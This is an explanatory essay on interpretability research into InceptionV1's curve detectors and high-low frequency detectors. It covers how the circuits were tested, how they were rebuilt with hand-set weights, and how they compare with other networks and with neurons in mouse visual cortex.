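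They call 55% conservative, since strong activations may matter more than their size implies, for example where max pooling discards the weaker ones. They attribute the remaining 45% to curves that the labeller missed and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Both probably happen, but nobody measured how much of the 45% they explain. Someone who doubts the labels could still argue that nearly half of this neuron's output has little to do with curves. This makes the purity claim the least secure of the four, although the unexplained part consists mainly of weak responses and nobody found a second subject in it, such as the cars that 4e:55 also responds to.

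### Drawn curves and drawn corners

Cammarata and colleagues tested the neurons on curves they drew themselves, because photographs don't come with labels for the radius or angle of each curve. Neuroscientists use artificial stimuli in the same way, and had already used them to look for curve-detecting cells in animals. The team varied the orientation and curvature of a plain curve in small steps and plotted the neuron's response to each combination as a heatmap.

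Some of these simple drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neuron's positive activations tail off exponentially, so such a high value is less improbable than it would be in a bell-shaped distribution, but it is still far outside the neuron's normal range. The drawings that produced the strongest responses had about the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's feature visualization.

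The heatmap is triangular because the neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. A tight curve contains more orientations than a gentle one, and a full circle contains all of them, so some part of it will match however it is turned. The neuron also responds to a wide range of radii. It even responds partially to straight edges, which one could regard as curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues found that changing the colour of the drawings and whether the shapes were filled in made little difference.

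That tolerance raises the possibility that the neuron responds to any shape that runs in roughly the right direction. To check, the team drew angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. The neuron responded moderately when either line lay along the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to the shape of that curve. When the team rounded the corner off in stages, turning the angle into an arc, the peak response rose at every stage. Corners therefore excite the neuron only to the extent that they resemble curves. Drawings with a known shape can establish this in a way that photographs can't, and it is some of the best evidence in the article.

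The heatmaps also contain thin wisps, where a barely perceptible change in the curve moves the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the neurons fragile and say the problem is general, appearing as early as the Gabor filters of conv2d1. They varied only two properties of the curves, and suspected that a search over all the pixels would find worse examples. The label "detects curves" therefore predicts a neuron's typical response to a kind of curve, but two curves that look identical to a person may produce quite different outputs.

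### Ten neurons around a circle

To test the claim that the neurons form a family, the team gradually rotated photographs that excite one of them and recorded how all ten responded. Each neuron's response forms a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, the next starts. A graph of one neuron's response against orientation is called a tuning curve, and a joint tuning curve plots the whole family together. Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them on tuning curves and families in 2019.

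Cammarata also devised a more compact version, the radial tuning curve, which bends the graph into a circle. Direction from the centre shows the orientation of the stimulus, and distance from the centre shows the strength of the response, so each neuron's curve looks like a petal.

The ten petals leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues explain that the layer also has "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps. This weakens the argument somewhat, because the family covers every orientation only with help from neurons that don't meet its standard of purity.

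Radial tuning curves also made it easy to compare layers. InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. Those in conv2d2 respond to small curves at one orientation and more weakly at the orientation 180 degrees away, which the team calls an echo. The echoes persist in mixed3a but are gone in mixed3b. In the next layer, mixed4a, the label "curve detector" becomes doubtful. Dataset examples show that neuron 4a:406 responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, though it otherwise looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with confusing responses at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a tilted circle detector, and concede that interpretation can be subjective here.

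### The missing detectors

Four years later the gaps drew another researcher back to the same neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, suspected that the layer does represent the missing orientations, but through combinations of neurons. To find such combinations, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the outputs of a layer at one position, a list of numbers **x**, as

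**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + f₃**d₃** + …

Each **d** is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction in this image. The constant **b** is the same for all images. Training adjusts the directions to make the copy accurate, while penalising large values of f so that only a few directions are active at once. This is meant to make each direction stand for one thing.

For mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5×5 branch and trained on five billion samples of activity. There were eight times as many directions as neurons. Gorton then repeated the synthetic-curve experiment on the directions instead of the neurons. Some directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others peaked at orientations where no neuron did, and filled several of the gaps.

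Neuron 3b:359, a double curve detector, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. As the penalty rose, the double direction weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This suggests that the neuron holds two ordinary curve features in superposition.

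Gorton presented the work at an ICML 2024 workshop and described it as a very early report, with examples but no systematic survey. It also misses part of each curve detector because it covers only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all the branches together, no feature was confined to the 5×5 branch, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which is consistent with the branch findings of 2021.

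*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), published a few months later, automated the joint tuning curve. A group crosscoder finds features in the layer's responses to an image together with rotated and mirrored copies of it, so each feature comes with a record of how it changes as the image turns. Gorton used 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, whereas a line feature matched after half a turn, as expected. The features also clustered into groups that largely agreed with the families the Clarity team had sorted by hand. Gorton wrote that by then the field no longer favoured analysing individual neurons.

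Other researchers have since found curve detectors in a different kind of network. Cammarata and colleagues had planned a third publication on curves that would compare different models, but it is not among the thread's nine articles. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) supplies part of that comparison. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let the patches exchange information, instead of sliding small grids of weights across the image. In the second layer of one such network, sparse autoencoders produced features that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover the full range of angles. The researchers tested these features with the same radial tuning curves. This supports universality better than a resemblance between pictures would, because it compares responses to known stimuli, but it adds only one more network.

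### One curve feature or many

The new detectors may be a product of the autoencoder's training, which penalises the total strength of the directions it uses. Suppose two neurons respond most to curves at 0° and 60°, and a curve at 30° gives each an output of 6. An autoencoder with one direction for each neuron has to use two strengths of 6, a total of 12. If it also had a direction that mixes the two neurons equally, it could reproduce the same outputs with a single strength of about 8.5. Training therefore favours a separate "detector" for 30°, even though the two original neurons already determine the angle.

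Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this effect with points on a circle. With 4, 8 and then 24 directions, the autoencoder divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs, and it could use dozens of directions before more stopped helping. The circle was the same each time, so the number of directions reflected only the size of the autoencoder. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped dividing up the shape. Responses to real curves vary in strength as well as orientation, which is closer to this second case. Michaud and colleagues left open which case real networks resemble.

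Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the division did happen for InceptionV1's curves. Most of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Nick Cammarata is a co-author. Their method groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks can be active at once, but it doesn't penalise using several directions inside an active block, so a feature can be a whole region instead of a single direction. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation, whereas both neurons and ordinary autoencoders had needed a set of detectors.

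Fel and colleagues had given this block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and asked how it used them. They turned a synthetic curve through 360 degrees and broke the block's response into harmonics, patterns that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

| Repeats per turn | Share of the variation | Cannot distinguish a curve from a copy turned by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 360° |
| 2 | 18% | 180° |
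| 3 | 12% | 120° |

The first harmonic places the orientation θ at the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A neuron with weights cos φ and sin φ on these two coordinates computes cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ, which equals cos(θ − φ) and is largest when the curve's orientation is φ. If 0.7 is subtracted before the ReLU, the neuron fires only when the orientation is within about 45 degrees of φ. The responses of ten such neurons with different values of φ would look much like the ten petals. The second harmonic peaks twice per turn, and Fel and colleagues think the curve neurons whose responses repeat after 180 degrees use it. That would account for the echoes in the earlier layers.

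On this view, the number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 is somewhat arbitrary, like the number of directions on a compass. This view fits Gorton's results well. The gaps were orientations at which no single neuron happened to peak, and a larger autoencoder would presumably find still more "missing" detectors.

The harmonic description calls for caution, partly because harmonics can describe any response that repeats as the curve turns. Fel and colleagues therefore had to compare theirs with a random baseline, which they say came out very different. They also only observed the block in InceptionV1. They didn't move its activity along the circle to see whether later layers behave as though the curve had turned, though they did steer blocks in an image generator. The network also has to pass each neuron's output through its own ReLU before the next layer receives it, so the ten neurons remain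 real parts of the mechanism, whatever the best description of the layer as a whole.

Under this revision, each neuron still responds to drawn curves as Cammarata and colleagues measured in 2020. The revision casts most doubt on the claim, made in the thread's opening essay, that features correspond to directions. If Fel and colleagues are right, the best-studied feature in the network is a closed loop rather than a direction.

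### Natural science as the standard

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments for curve detectors and recommends them for testing any feature. Four are feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic examples and joint tuning, and the other three depend on the weights. Olah and colleagues say that together these seem to meet the standards used in neuroscience, but they admit they can't rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus.

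Olah and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience because their own field had no agreed standard. Following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, they describe interpretability as a field without a paradigm, whose members disagree about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. Researchers trained in deep learning tend to want a benchmark that scores interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction tend to want user studies. Olah and colleagues point out that both measure whether a method is useful, not whether its findings are true. They propose to study a network as biologists study an organism, and to make claims about it that an experiment could prove false. Claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely, let alone test, so they begin with very small parts.

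Gorton, the transformer researchers, and Fel and colleagues all reused the synthetic curves or the radial tuning curve on new objects and with new methods. Their results corrected the 2020 account of the curve detectors without overturning it. A benchmark score for a 2020 method would probably have been less useful to them.

But Cammarata and colleagues never said beforehand what share of the expected value would count against them, or how large a gap in the circle would refute the family claim. When the results were untidy, they offered explanations, most of them plausible. A gross failure, such as a visualization that showed cats instead of curves, would surely have changed their minds, but a reader can't tell how bad a more moderate failure would have had to be to do the same.

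A study of one neuron also can't show how well its methods work in general. In the Tübingen experiments, people predicted neurons' behaviour better from photographs than from feature visualizations. Nobody could have learned this by studying 3b:379 alone, because it required testing many neurons with many people who had no stake in the answer. User studies and benchmarks can therefore test the methods that the natural-science approach relies on.

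The vision-transformer study relied more on this approach. Its researchers annotated about 6,600 features and cross-checked one another's labels. They also rated features and raw neurons without knowing which was which, and had 16 people from outside the field do the same. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. These checks guard against one person's enthusiasm much better than Cammarata's solo labelling did, but they prove much less about any one feature, since a feature can be easy to interpret and the interpretation still be wrong.

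Perhaps the hardest objection to meet is that "detects curves" is only a verbal description, while a complete account of 3b:379 would let us calculate the number it produces for a given image. The sequel, *Curve Circuits*, comes closer to such an account. It sets the weights of an artificial version by hand and measures how closely its responses to the synthetic curves match the original's.

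## How the curve detectors are built, and the copy written by hand

Tests with drawn curves show what a neuron detects, but not how the network detects it. To learn how, the Clarity team read the weights leading into the ten curve detectors of mixed3b. The main inputs are line detectors and earlier, cruder curve detectors. Olah and colleagues described part of this circuit in *Zoom In*. *Curve Circuits* traces the whole circuit from the simplest edge detectors to the curve detectors, then rebuilds it by hand.

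### One grid of 25 weights

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and their weights form 5×5 grids. Take a detector for arches, meaning curves that bulge upwards. These invented weights connect it to an early curve detector that also prefers arches:

```
 0   0  -1   0   0
 0   2   3   2   0
 2   0  -1   0   2
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

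The positive weights form an arch, and the weights elsewhere are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron's total is therefore highest when the early detector fires all along the arch, which happens when one long curve runs through those positions. Olah and colleagues call the short pieces "tangent curves" because each must follow the long curve's direction at that point.

Early detectors with a slightly different orientation also excite the neuron, and Olah and colleagues often found stronger positive weights on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better. On an arch, for example, an early detector tilted clockwise fits the right end better than the left.

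Early detectors for the opposite orientation, a bowl that bulges downwards, inhibit the neuron at every point along the arch. This inhibition may be why the later detectors lack echoes, the early detectors' weaker responses to opposite curves. Some invented outputs at a single position show how that could work. The weight is 3 from the early arch detector and −3 from the early bowl detector.

| Shape at that position | Early arch detector | Early bowl detector | Contribution |
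|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| Bowl | 4 | 10 | −18 |
| Straight line | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Without the negative weight, the bowl would add 12 and the straight line 15. The real cancellation can't be complete, since the curve detectors still respond a little to straight edges.

### From edges to curves

The earlier steps work in much the same way. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised them in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly digest of AI alignment research. The network combines Gabor filters into "proto-lines", proto-lines into lines and early curves, and lines and early curves into full curves. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next neuron detects.

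Some neurons in the earlier layers seem to have more specialised jobs. In conv2d2, for example, "concentric curve" neurons respond most strongly to several nested curves of increasing radius. Cammarata and colleagues believe that these neurons help the later detectors respond to such a wide range of radii.

The wiring may also explain combing, the short lines that stick out at right angles in the curve detectors' feature visualizations. A curve detector has to distinguish one strong curve from a texture of repeated lines, and it seems to do this partly through weak inhibition from lines parallel to the curve. One hypothesis from Cammarata and colleagues is that the network may arrange some of this inhibition indirectly. Suppose a neuron that responds to perpendicular lines adds 5 to the curve detector's total, and parallel lines inhibit that neuron. The parallel lines can then take away the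 5 but no more, because the neuron's output stops at zero, whereas a direct negative weight would have no such limit. Real perpendicular lines would also excite the curve detector, so its feature visualization would show them.

### Equivariance, or one diagram for a family

A detector for curves that bulge to the right needs the same weights as the arch detector, turned clockwise by 90 degrees:

```
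 0   0   2   0   0
 0   0   0   2   0
 0   0  -1   3  -1
 0   0   0   2   0
 0   0   2   0   0
```

The input changes as well, since this grid belongs to the early detector for curves that bulge to the right. Olah and colleagues call this pattern equivariance in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They take the term from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, in which a function f is equivariant if

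f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Here x is an image, g is a rotation, and f(x) is the list of the curve detectors' outputs at one position. The left side means turning the image and then reading off the outputs. The right side means reading off the outputs first and then moving each one along the list. The function is equivariant if both give the same list.

Suppose four detectors prefer curves that bulge up, right, down and left, and an arch gives the outputs (9, 1, 0, 1). After a clockwise quarter turn, the curve bulges to the right and the outputs should be (1, 9, 1, 0), the same four numbers shifted one place to the right, with the last moved to the front.

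The weights have a matching symmetry. If T turns a neuron's preferred orientation by a fixed angle, the weights from neuron a to neuron b satisfy

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

provided the grid turns too. Four early detectors and four later ones have 16 grids between them. But each pair has one of only four relationships: the same orientation, opposite orientations, or a quarter turn in either direction. A reader who understands four grids can therefore work out the other twelve by rotation. Olah and colleagues simplify their diagram further by drawing attention to two relationships, excitation from the same orientation and inhibition from the opposite one.

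The Circuits articles compare equivariance to an inlined function, which is code that a compiler has copied into every place that uses it. A programmer who recognises the copies has to understand the code only once. Shah says equivariance reduces the amount to explain in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50. He describes the circuit as having around 50,000 parameters, so this would leave the equivalent of about 1,000.

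How much work the shortcut saves depends on how exact the copies are. Olah and colleagues say in a note that they chose the four detectors in their diagram for their clean weights and even spacing, so it shows the pattern at its best. The ten real detectors are not spaced evenly at 36 degrees, as the gaps in the radial tuning curve show. Olah and colleagues also warn that one neuron in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which a reader who has studied only the template would miss. Someone also has to find the family first, which meant poring through neurons.

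Equivariance also helps explain how later layers use the curve detectors. A neuron that takes input from curve detectors of every orientation, each at its matching position around a ring, detects circles and responds the same way however the image is rotated. Olah and colleagues found that this arrangement builds small circles from small curves and, in later layers, large circles from large curves. They count this use as evidence for the label "curve detector", since one would expect a network to use curves to build circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

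The idea that networks learn such symmetries predates the Circuits articles. Gorton credits Lenc and Vedaldi, who found evidence of equivariance in 2015 by studying linear maps between a network's representations of transformed images. The Circuits articles traced the symmetry to particular neurons and weights.

Olah and colleagues also tested their understanding by training a model loosely based on InceptionV1 with symmetry built in. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. They didn't try to tune the model and its accuracy was "abysmal", but its version of mixed3b contained counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur. They regard this as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the informative result is that the copied neurons again learned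 to detect curves and parted fur.

### Fifty thousand weights without training

In the 2020 conference slides, Olah asks how the team could know it wasn't fooling itself. One answer is a "clean room" copy of the curve detectors. The term comes from software, where it means a program written from a description of another program, without access to the original code. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new network that had hundreds of neurons over five layers leading up to curve detectors. Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*, which calls the result an "artificial artificial neural network". According to Shah, one author set the weights without looking at the original network.

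A small program can fill in so many weights because a rule for one grid can also produce its rotations. This invented rule shows how little such a program needs. If β is the direction in which the later detector's curve bulges at a given point, and α is the direction in which the early detector's preferred curve bulges, the weight at that point is cos(α − β). Every weight away from the curve is zero. For an arch, β is 0° at the top, 40° at the right end and −40° at the left end.

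| Early detector | Left end | Top | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same orientation (α = 0°) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Tilted clockwise (α = 40°) | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Opposite (α = 180°) | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Under the rule, one detector excites another along the whole curve when they have the same orientation, excites it more strongly on the better-fitting side when one is tilted relative to the other, and inhibits it when they have opposite orientations. Olah and colleagues found the same three patterns in the real weights. Turning both detectors by the same angle adds the same amount to α and β, so their difference stays the same and the whole pattern of weights turns with the detectors.

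The team tested the hand-written network on the same kind of synthetic curves as the original neurons, and *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written neurons approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Shah notes that the copy, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. He still called it a powerful validation that at least one author really understands the curve detectors, though he added that 50,000 parameters is far fewer than the billions in large language models.

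### What the match leaves open

The match shows that the team's algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. Writing the neurons by hand is a much harder test of the algorithm than describing it plausibly, because a description can leave out a necessary step without anyone noticing. If the algorithm had a serious gap, the hand-written neurons would respond to the wrong shapes or not at all.

The handwritten copy doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, or that it uses nothing else. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce identical results. Evidence about InceptionV1's own method has to come from its weights, and the large ones fit the account well. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything else would make the neurons fire, but they said they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

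The trouble with colours and textures suggests that some of the omitted connections matter. Cammarata studied how the network's shape neurons gradually take in texture and "cosmetic" neurons from one layer to the next. The copy may lack that part of the mechanism and so reproduce the geometry of curve detection, but not everything that makes it work on photographs. Plain drawings of curves are also the easiest case for an algorithm designed around their geometry, and results on them can't explain the 45% of 3b:379's average output that came from photographs without a labelled curve.

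The copy also fell short of a strict clean-room process, which in software usually means that one team studies the original and another, which has never seen it, writes the copy. Olah had been studying InceptionV1's weights since 2018, so he could have drawn on knowledge that the written explanation leaves out. If someone who had only read the article could write working weights, that would be better evidence that the explanation is complete, and it would also test how well the article works as teaching.

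Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies leaving all the other connections out of a diagram such as the car circuit. They worked with trained networks, including InceptionV1, instead of building a copy. They removed connections and measured how well this preserved one neuron's responses to 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They didn't retrain the networks, so every remaining weight kept its original value.

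In AlexNet, 12,864 grids of weights lead, directly or through other neurons, to neuron 56 of the third convolutional layer. Hamblin and colleagues kept only 13 of them, few enough to draw in a single diagram, and the neuron's responses remained highly correlated with the originals. For other neurons, the correlation fell much sooner as grids were removed, so not every feature has such a compact circuit. Choosing connections by their estimated effect on the neuron also worked better than choosing those with the largest weights, which is another reason to distrust lists of connections ranked by weight.

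Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so a reduced circuit that always gave half the original response would score a perfect 1. The result also shows only that the remaining connections are sufficient, since some of the deleted ones might have done the same job. But the experiment improves on the hand-written copy by using the network's own weights and testing them on photographs. Running the same comparison with only the line and early-curve inputs of 3b:379 would show how much of the neuron's behaviour on photographs the published algorithm accounts for.

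## High-low frequency detectors: explaining a feature nobody expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that nobody on the team expected. The team found them while cataloguing the early layers, and Olah and colleagues admit that they were "initially confused" by them. Curve detectors were less surprising, because Nick Cammarata and his co-authors knew what a curve was before they looked for neurons that detect one. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three co-authors used the high-low frequency detectors to answer the worry that the Circuits approach might work only for features people would have guessed anyway.

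### Fine detail, smooth areas and focus

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. Fur, gravel and small print have a high spatial frequency because light and dark alternate every few pixels, while a cloudy sky has a low one because its brightness changes gradually. A high-low frequency detector fires when one side of the image region it covers has fine detail and the other is smooth, and each detector responds most strongly to a change in a particular direction.

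Cameras produce this contrast all the time. A lens brings only one distance into focus, and light from nearer or farther objects spreads over several pixels, so each pixel records roughly the average of its neighbourhood. Averaging each pair of neighbours in two invented rows of pixels shows the effect:

```
            sharp              blurred
fine        1 5 1 5 1 5 1      3 3 3 3 3 3
coarse      1 1 1 5 5 5 5      1 1 3 5 5 5
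```

The blur removes the fine pattern completely but hardly changes the coarse one. In a photograph of a bird in front of distant leaves, the image therefore changes from finely detailed to smooth at the bird's outline. A detector that compares the brightness of the two sides can miss that outline if their averages are equal, but the frequency still changes there. Olah and colleagues think the network uses these neurons as one of several rough ways to find object edges, especially when the background is out of focus.

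### From pictures to drawn tests

The name "high-low frequency detector" means little to most readers, so the article starts with feature visualizations, which show a busy pattern on one side and a blur on the other. When Schubert and colleagues added the term that favours varied images, the visualizations of neuron 3a:136 all kept this contrast.

A reader could still misunderstand these pictures, for example by taking the green and magenta on the busy side as a sign that the neuron detects colour. The article therefore turns to the ImageNet photographs that excite 3a:136 most. Many show a textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. But the neuron doesn't simply detect the outlines of objects, because it also fires where the amount of fine detail changes and no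 object ends. Examples include the text of a watermark and the place where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen.

Finally, Schubert drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. He rotated them in steps, varied the ratio between the two frequencies, and plotted each neuron's response to every combination. Each neuron responded to a limited range of directions, and together they covered the full circle. The drawings contain no birds or microphones, so the neurons can't have been responding to something else that often accompanies a change of frequency in photographs.

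This sequence works well for an unfamiliar feature because each kind of evidence rules out a misreading that the previous one allowed. But the evidence is less thorough than it was for curves. The photographs are the ones that most strongly activate a single neuron, and the article doesn't examine what makes these neurons fire weakly. Curves accounted for 55% of the average output of 3b:379, but the article gives no comparable figure for any of the fifteen high-low frequency detectors.

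### Two ingredients, placed differently

Schubert and colleagues considered two ways the network could build such a detector. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain cruder neurons that respond to the same change in a particular direction, much as early curve detectors feed later ones. Or it might contain only neurons that respond to fine or smooth texture regardless of direction, in which case the direction would have to come from the positions of the positive and negative weights.

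The weights support the second possibility. Most of the strong inputs to 3a:110 fall into two groups. One group excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. Other detectors in the family have the same two groups of inputs, with the grids turned to different angles. One group appears to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

NMF gives a compact summary of this pattern. For six of the detectors, it approximates the weight from conv2d2 neuron i to detector d at position (x, y) as

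W_d[x, y, i] ≈ H_d[x, y] × h[i] + L_d[x, y] × l[i].

The list h defines a high-frequency factor, and l defines a low-frequency factor. All six detectors share these lists and differ only in the maps H_d and L_d, which give the positions where each factor excites or inhibits the detector.

Both factors are weighted sums of conv2d2 neurons. The five largest weights are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55 for high frequency, and 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34 for low frequency. The proportions within each list are meaningful, but the larger high-frequency weights don't show that fine texture matters more, because doubling every entry in h and halving every entry in H_d would leave the product unchanged. The fifth high-frequency neuron has 59% of the weight of the first, compared with 77% for low frequency, so the low-frequency weights are spread more evenly.

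The formula gives the reader far fewer numbers to examine. Conv2d2 has 192 neurons and the grids are 3×3, so the six detectors have 6 × 192 × 9 = 10,368 expanded weights. The formula uses only 2 × 192 + 6 × 2 × 9 = 492 numbers, which a figure can present as two recipes and twelve small maps. The reviewer at Dynamically Typed called this section of the article "very cool".

The two maps for each detector are nearly opposite, so wherever one factor excites the detector, the other inhibits it. Suppose a detector prefers fine detail on the left. Reduced to three positions, its high-frequency map might be (1, 0, −1) and its low-frequency map (−1, 0, 1). With invented outputs for the two factors, its totals would be:

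| Image | High-frequency factor | Low-frequency factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 8, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 16 |
| Smooth left, fine right | 0, 4, 8 | 8, 4, 0 | −16 |
| Fine everywhere | 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Smooth everywhere | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |

The ReLU turns −16 into zero, so the detector fires only for the first image. Rotating both maps a quarter turn gives a detector for fine detail above a smooth area.

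What the two NMF factors respond to is more informative than their number, which the user of NMF chooses. Voss tested them on artificial images, each filled with a single frequency, at different angles. Each factor responded to the frequencies its name implies, mostly regardless of angle. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain the colours in the feature visualizations.

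Schubert and colleagues point out that InceptionV1 may make the factors look unusually clean, because the bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a already splits the weights into two steps, much as the factorization does. They say that similar factors also appear in networks without this bottleneck. They don't report how much of the variation in the weights the two factors leave unexplained.

Schubert and colleagues describe one input that doesn't fit neatly. Neuron 181 in conv2d2 already detects a contrast between textures, so 3a:70 could have taken its direction from that neuron. The weights between them should then form a solid positive stripe down the middle, but they look like the weights from an ordinary fine-texture neuron. They guess that neuron 181 may respond more strongly to high frequencies.

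### How later neurons use the signal

High-low frequency detectors feed mainly into boundary detectors in the next layer, such as 3b:345, the neuron whose expanded weights cancel. They excite 3b:345 along a vertical line. Edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines also excite it, so it can still respond to an outline when one of these cues is missing.

Later neurons also use the absence of a boundary. High-low frequency detectors at some angles strongly excite neuron 3b:314, which detects a double boundary. Those at other angles inhibit it in places where the object should continue without a break, since a change of frequency there is evidence against the shape. These detectors also contribute to neurons that detect bumps, hourglass shapes and certain textures.

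Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the strength of their connections from the whole family of high-low frequency detectors, and found that eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. This count is weaker evidence than it appears, because they don't say how many of the layer's 480 neurons are boundary detectors, so we can't tell how many to expect by chance. It is also partly circular, because the team had used input from these detectors as one of the signs that a neuron was a boundary detector. The diagram of 3b:345 is more convincing, because it shows several different cues aligned along the same vertical line.

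### Was the explanation fitted afterwards?

Cammarata may have seen what he hoped to see when he labelled faint curves. That bias is a much smaller concern with high-low frequency detectors, because nobody was hoping to find changes of spatial frequency. But researchers with no prior idea can invent a description to fit a set of pictures, and it will naturally fit them.

A fairer test is to check the description against evidence that didn't inspire it, such as the drawn images and the weights. If the team had misread the pictures, there would be no particular reason for the inputs to divide into fine-texture and smooth-texture neurons, let alone for the two groups to have opposite effects on opposite sides. It would be hard to get that arrangement by choosing a flattering description.

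The explanation of why the network needs these neurons has had much less testing. Schubert and colleagues say the detectors "often" fire for a sharp object against a blurred background, but they don't count how often. They also didn't remove the fifteen neurons to see whether the network's accuracy falls most on such photographs. If blur is the main reason for the detectors, they should be rarer in a network trained on images in which everything is in focus. Schubert and colleagues accept that some artificial dataset might not produce them, but they didn't try one.

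Olah and colleagues had said that all seven arguments for curve detectors could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors. The article doesn't include the most demanding one, a copy with hand-set weights. Such a copy should be easier to write than the curve circuit was, because it needs only two recipes and a pair of maps per detector.

The team chose to write about a puzzling family of neurons that it had explained, while many neurons in the next layer still belonged to no family. The case shows that people can understand a feature they didn't expect, but it is little evidence of how often they will succeed.

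### The same detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each network has its own family covering the full circle of directions, and all the families sit between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks. This narrow range overstates how closely the positions agree, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving one layer either way would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

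The wiring is better evidence for universality. Schubert repeated the factorization on AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, and each time got one high-frequency factor and one low-frequency factor, with nearly opposite maps. *Zoom In* had said that a proper case for universality would show the same weight structure between matching features in several models. This comparison shows that for one step of one circuit.

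Networks trained on the same photographs also learn from the same blurred backgrounds, so the training data could explain much of the similarity. The article checks this with a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. That network contains some candidate detectors, but the article lists only three directions for them.

### Two-part neurons in the mouse

In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested that artificial networks might predict features that biologists had not yet found in brains. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. They wrote that a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis".

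Something similar has since been found in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to design 20 images per neuron, as different from one another as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85% of the neuron's best. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image.

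For many neurons, one part of the view had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other part could contain any crop from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built images with this structure, which produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images. Images made from texture alone produced 31%. They measured these responses in live mice, so the two-part structure is not just an artifact of the predictive network.

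The link to spatial frequency is less direct. In about 77% of neurons, the part that accepted any crop preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. To test whether the neurons respond to boundaries between frequencies, Ding and colleagues took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled each bird and its background with stripes. Of the modelled neurons, 39.2% responded most to a boundary where only the frequency changed, 21.6% to one where only the direction of the stripes changed, and 38.3% to one where both did. But they tested the striped images only on the predictive network, not on the mice. With natural photographs, the predicted responses correlated only weakly with the frequency in each part (medians of 0.09 and −0.14).

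The mouse neurons also seem more selective than their counterparts in InceptionV1. The high-frequency factor responds to fine texture in general. In the mouse, replacing a neuron's preferred texture with another neuron's reduced its response to 74%, and replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55%. Schubert and colleagues didn't test whether one side of their detectors tolerates shifts better than the other, the defining property of the mouse neurons.

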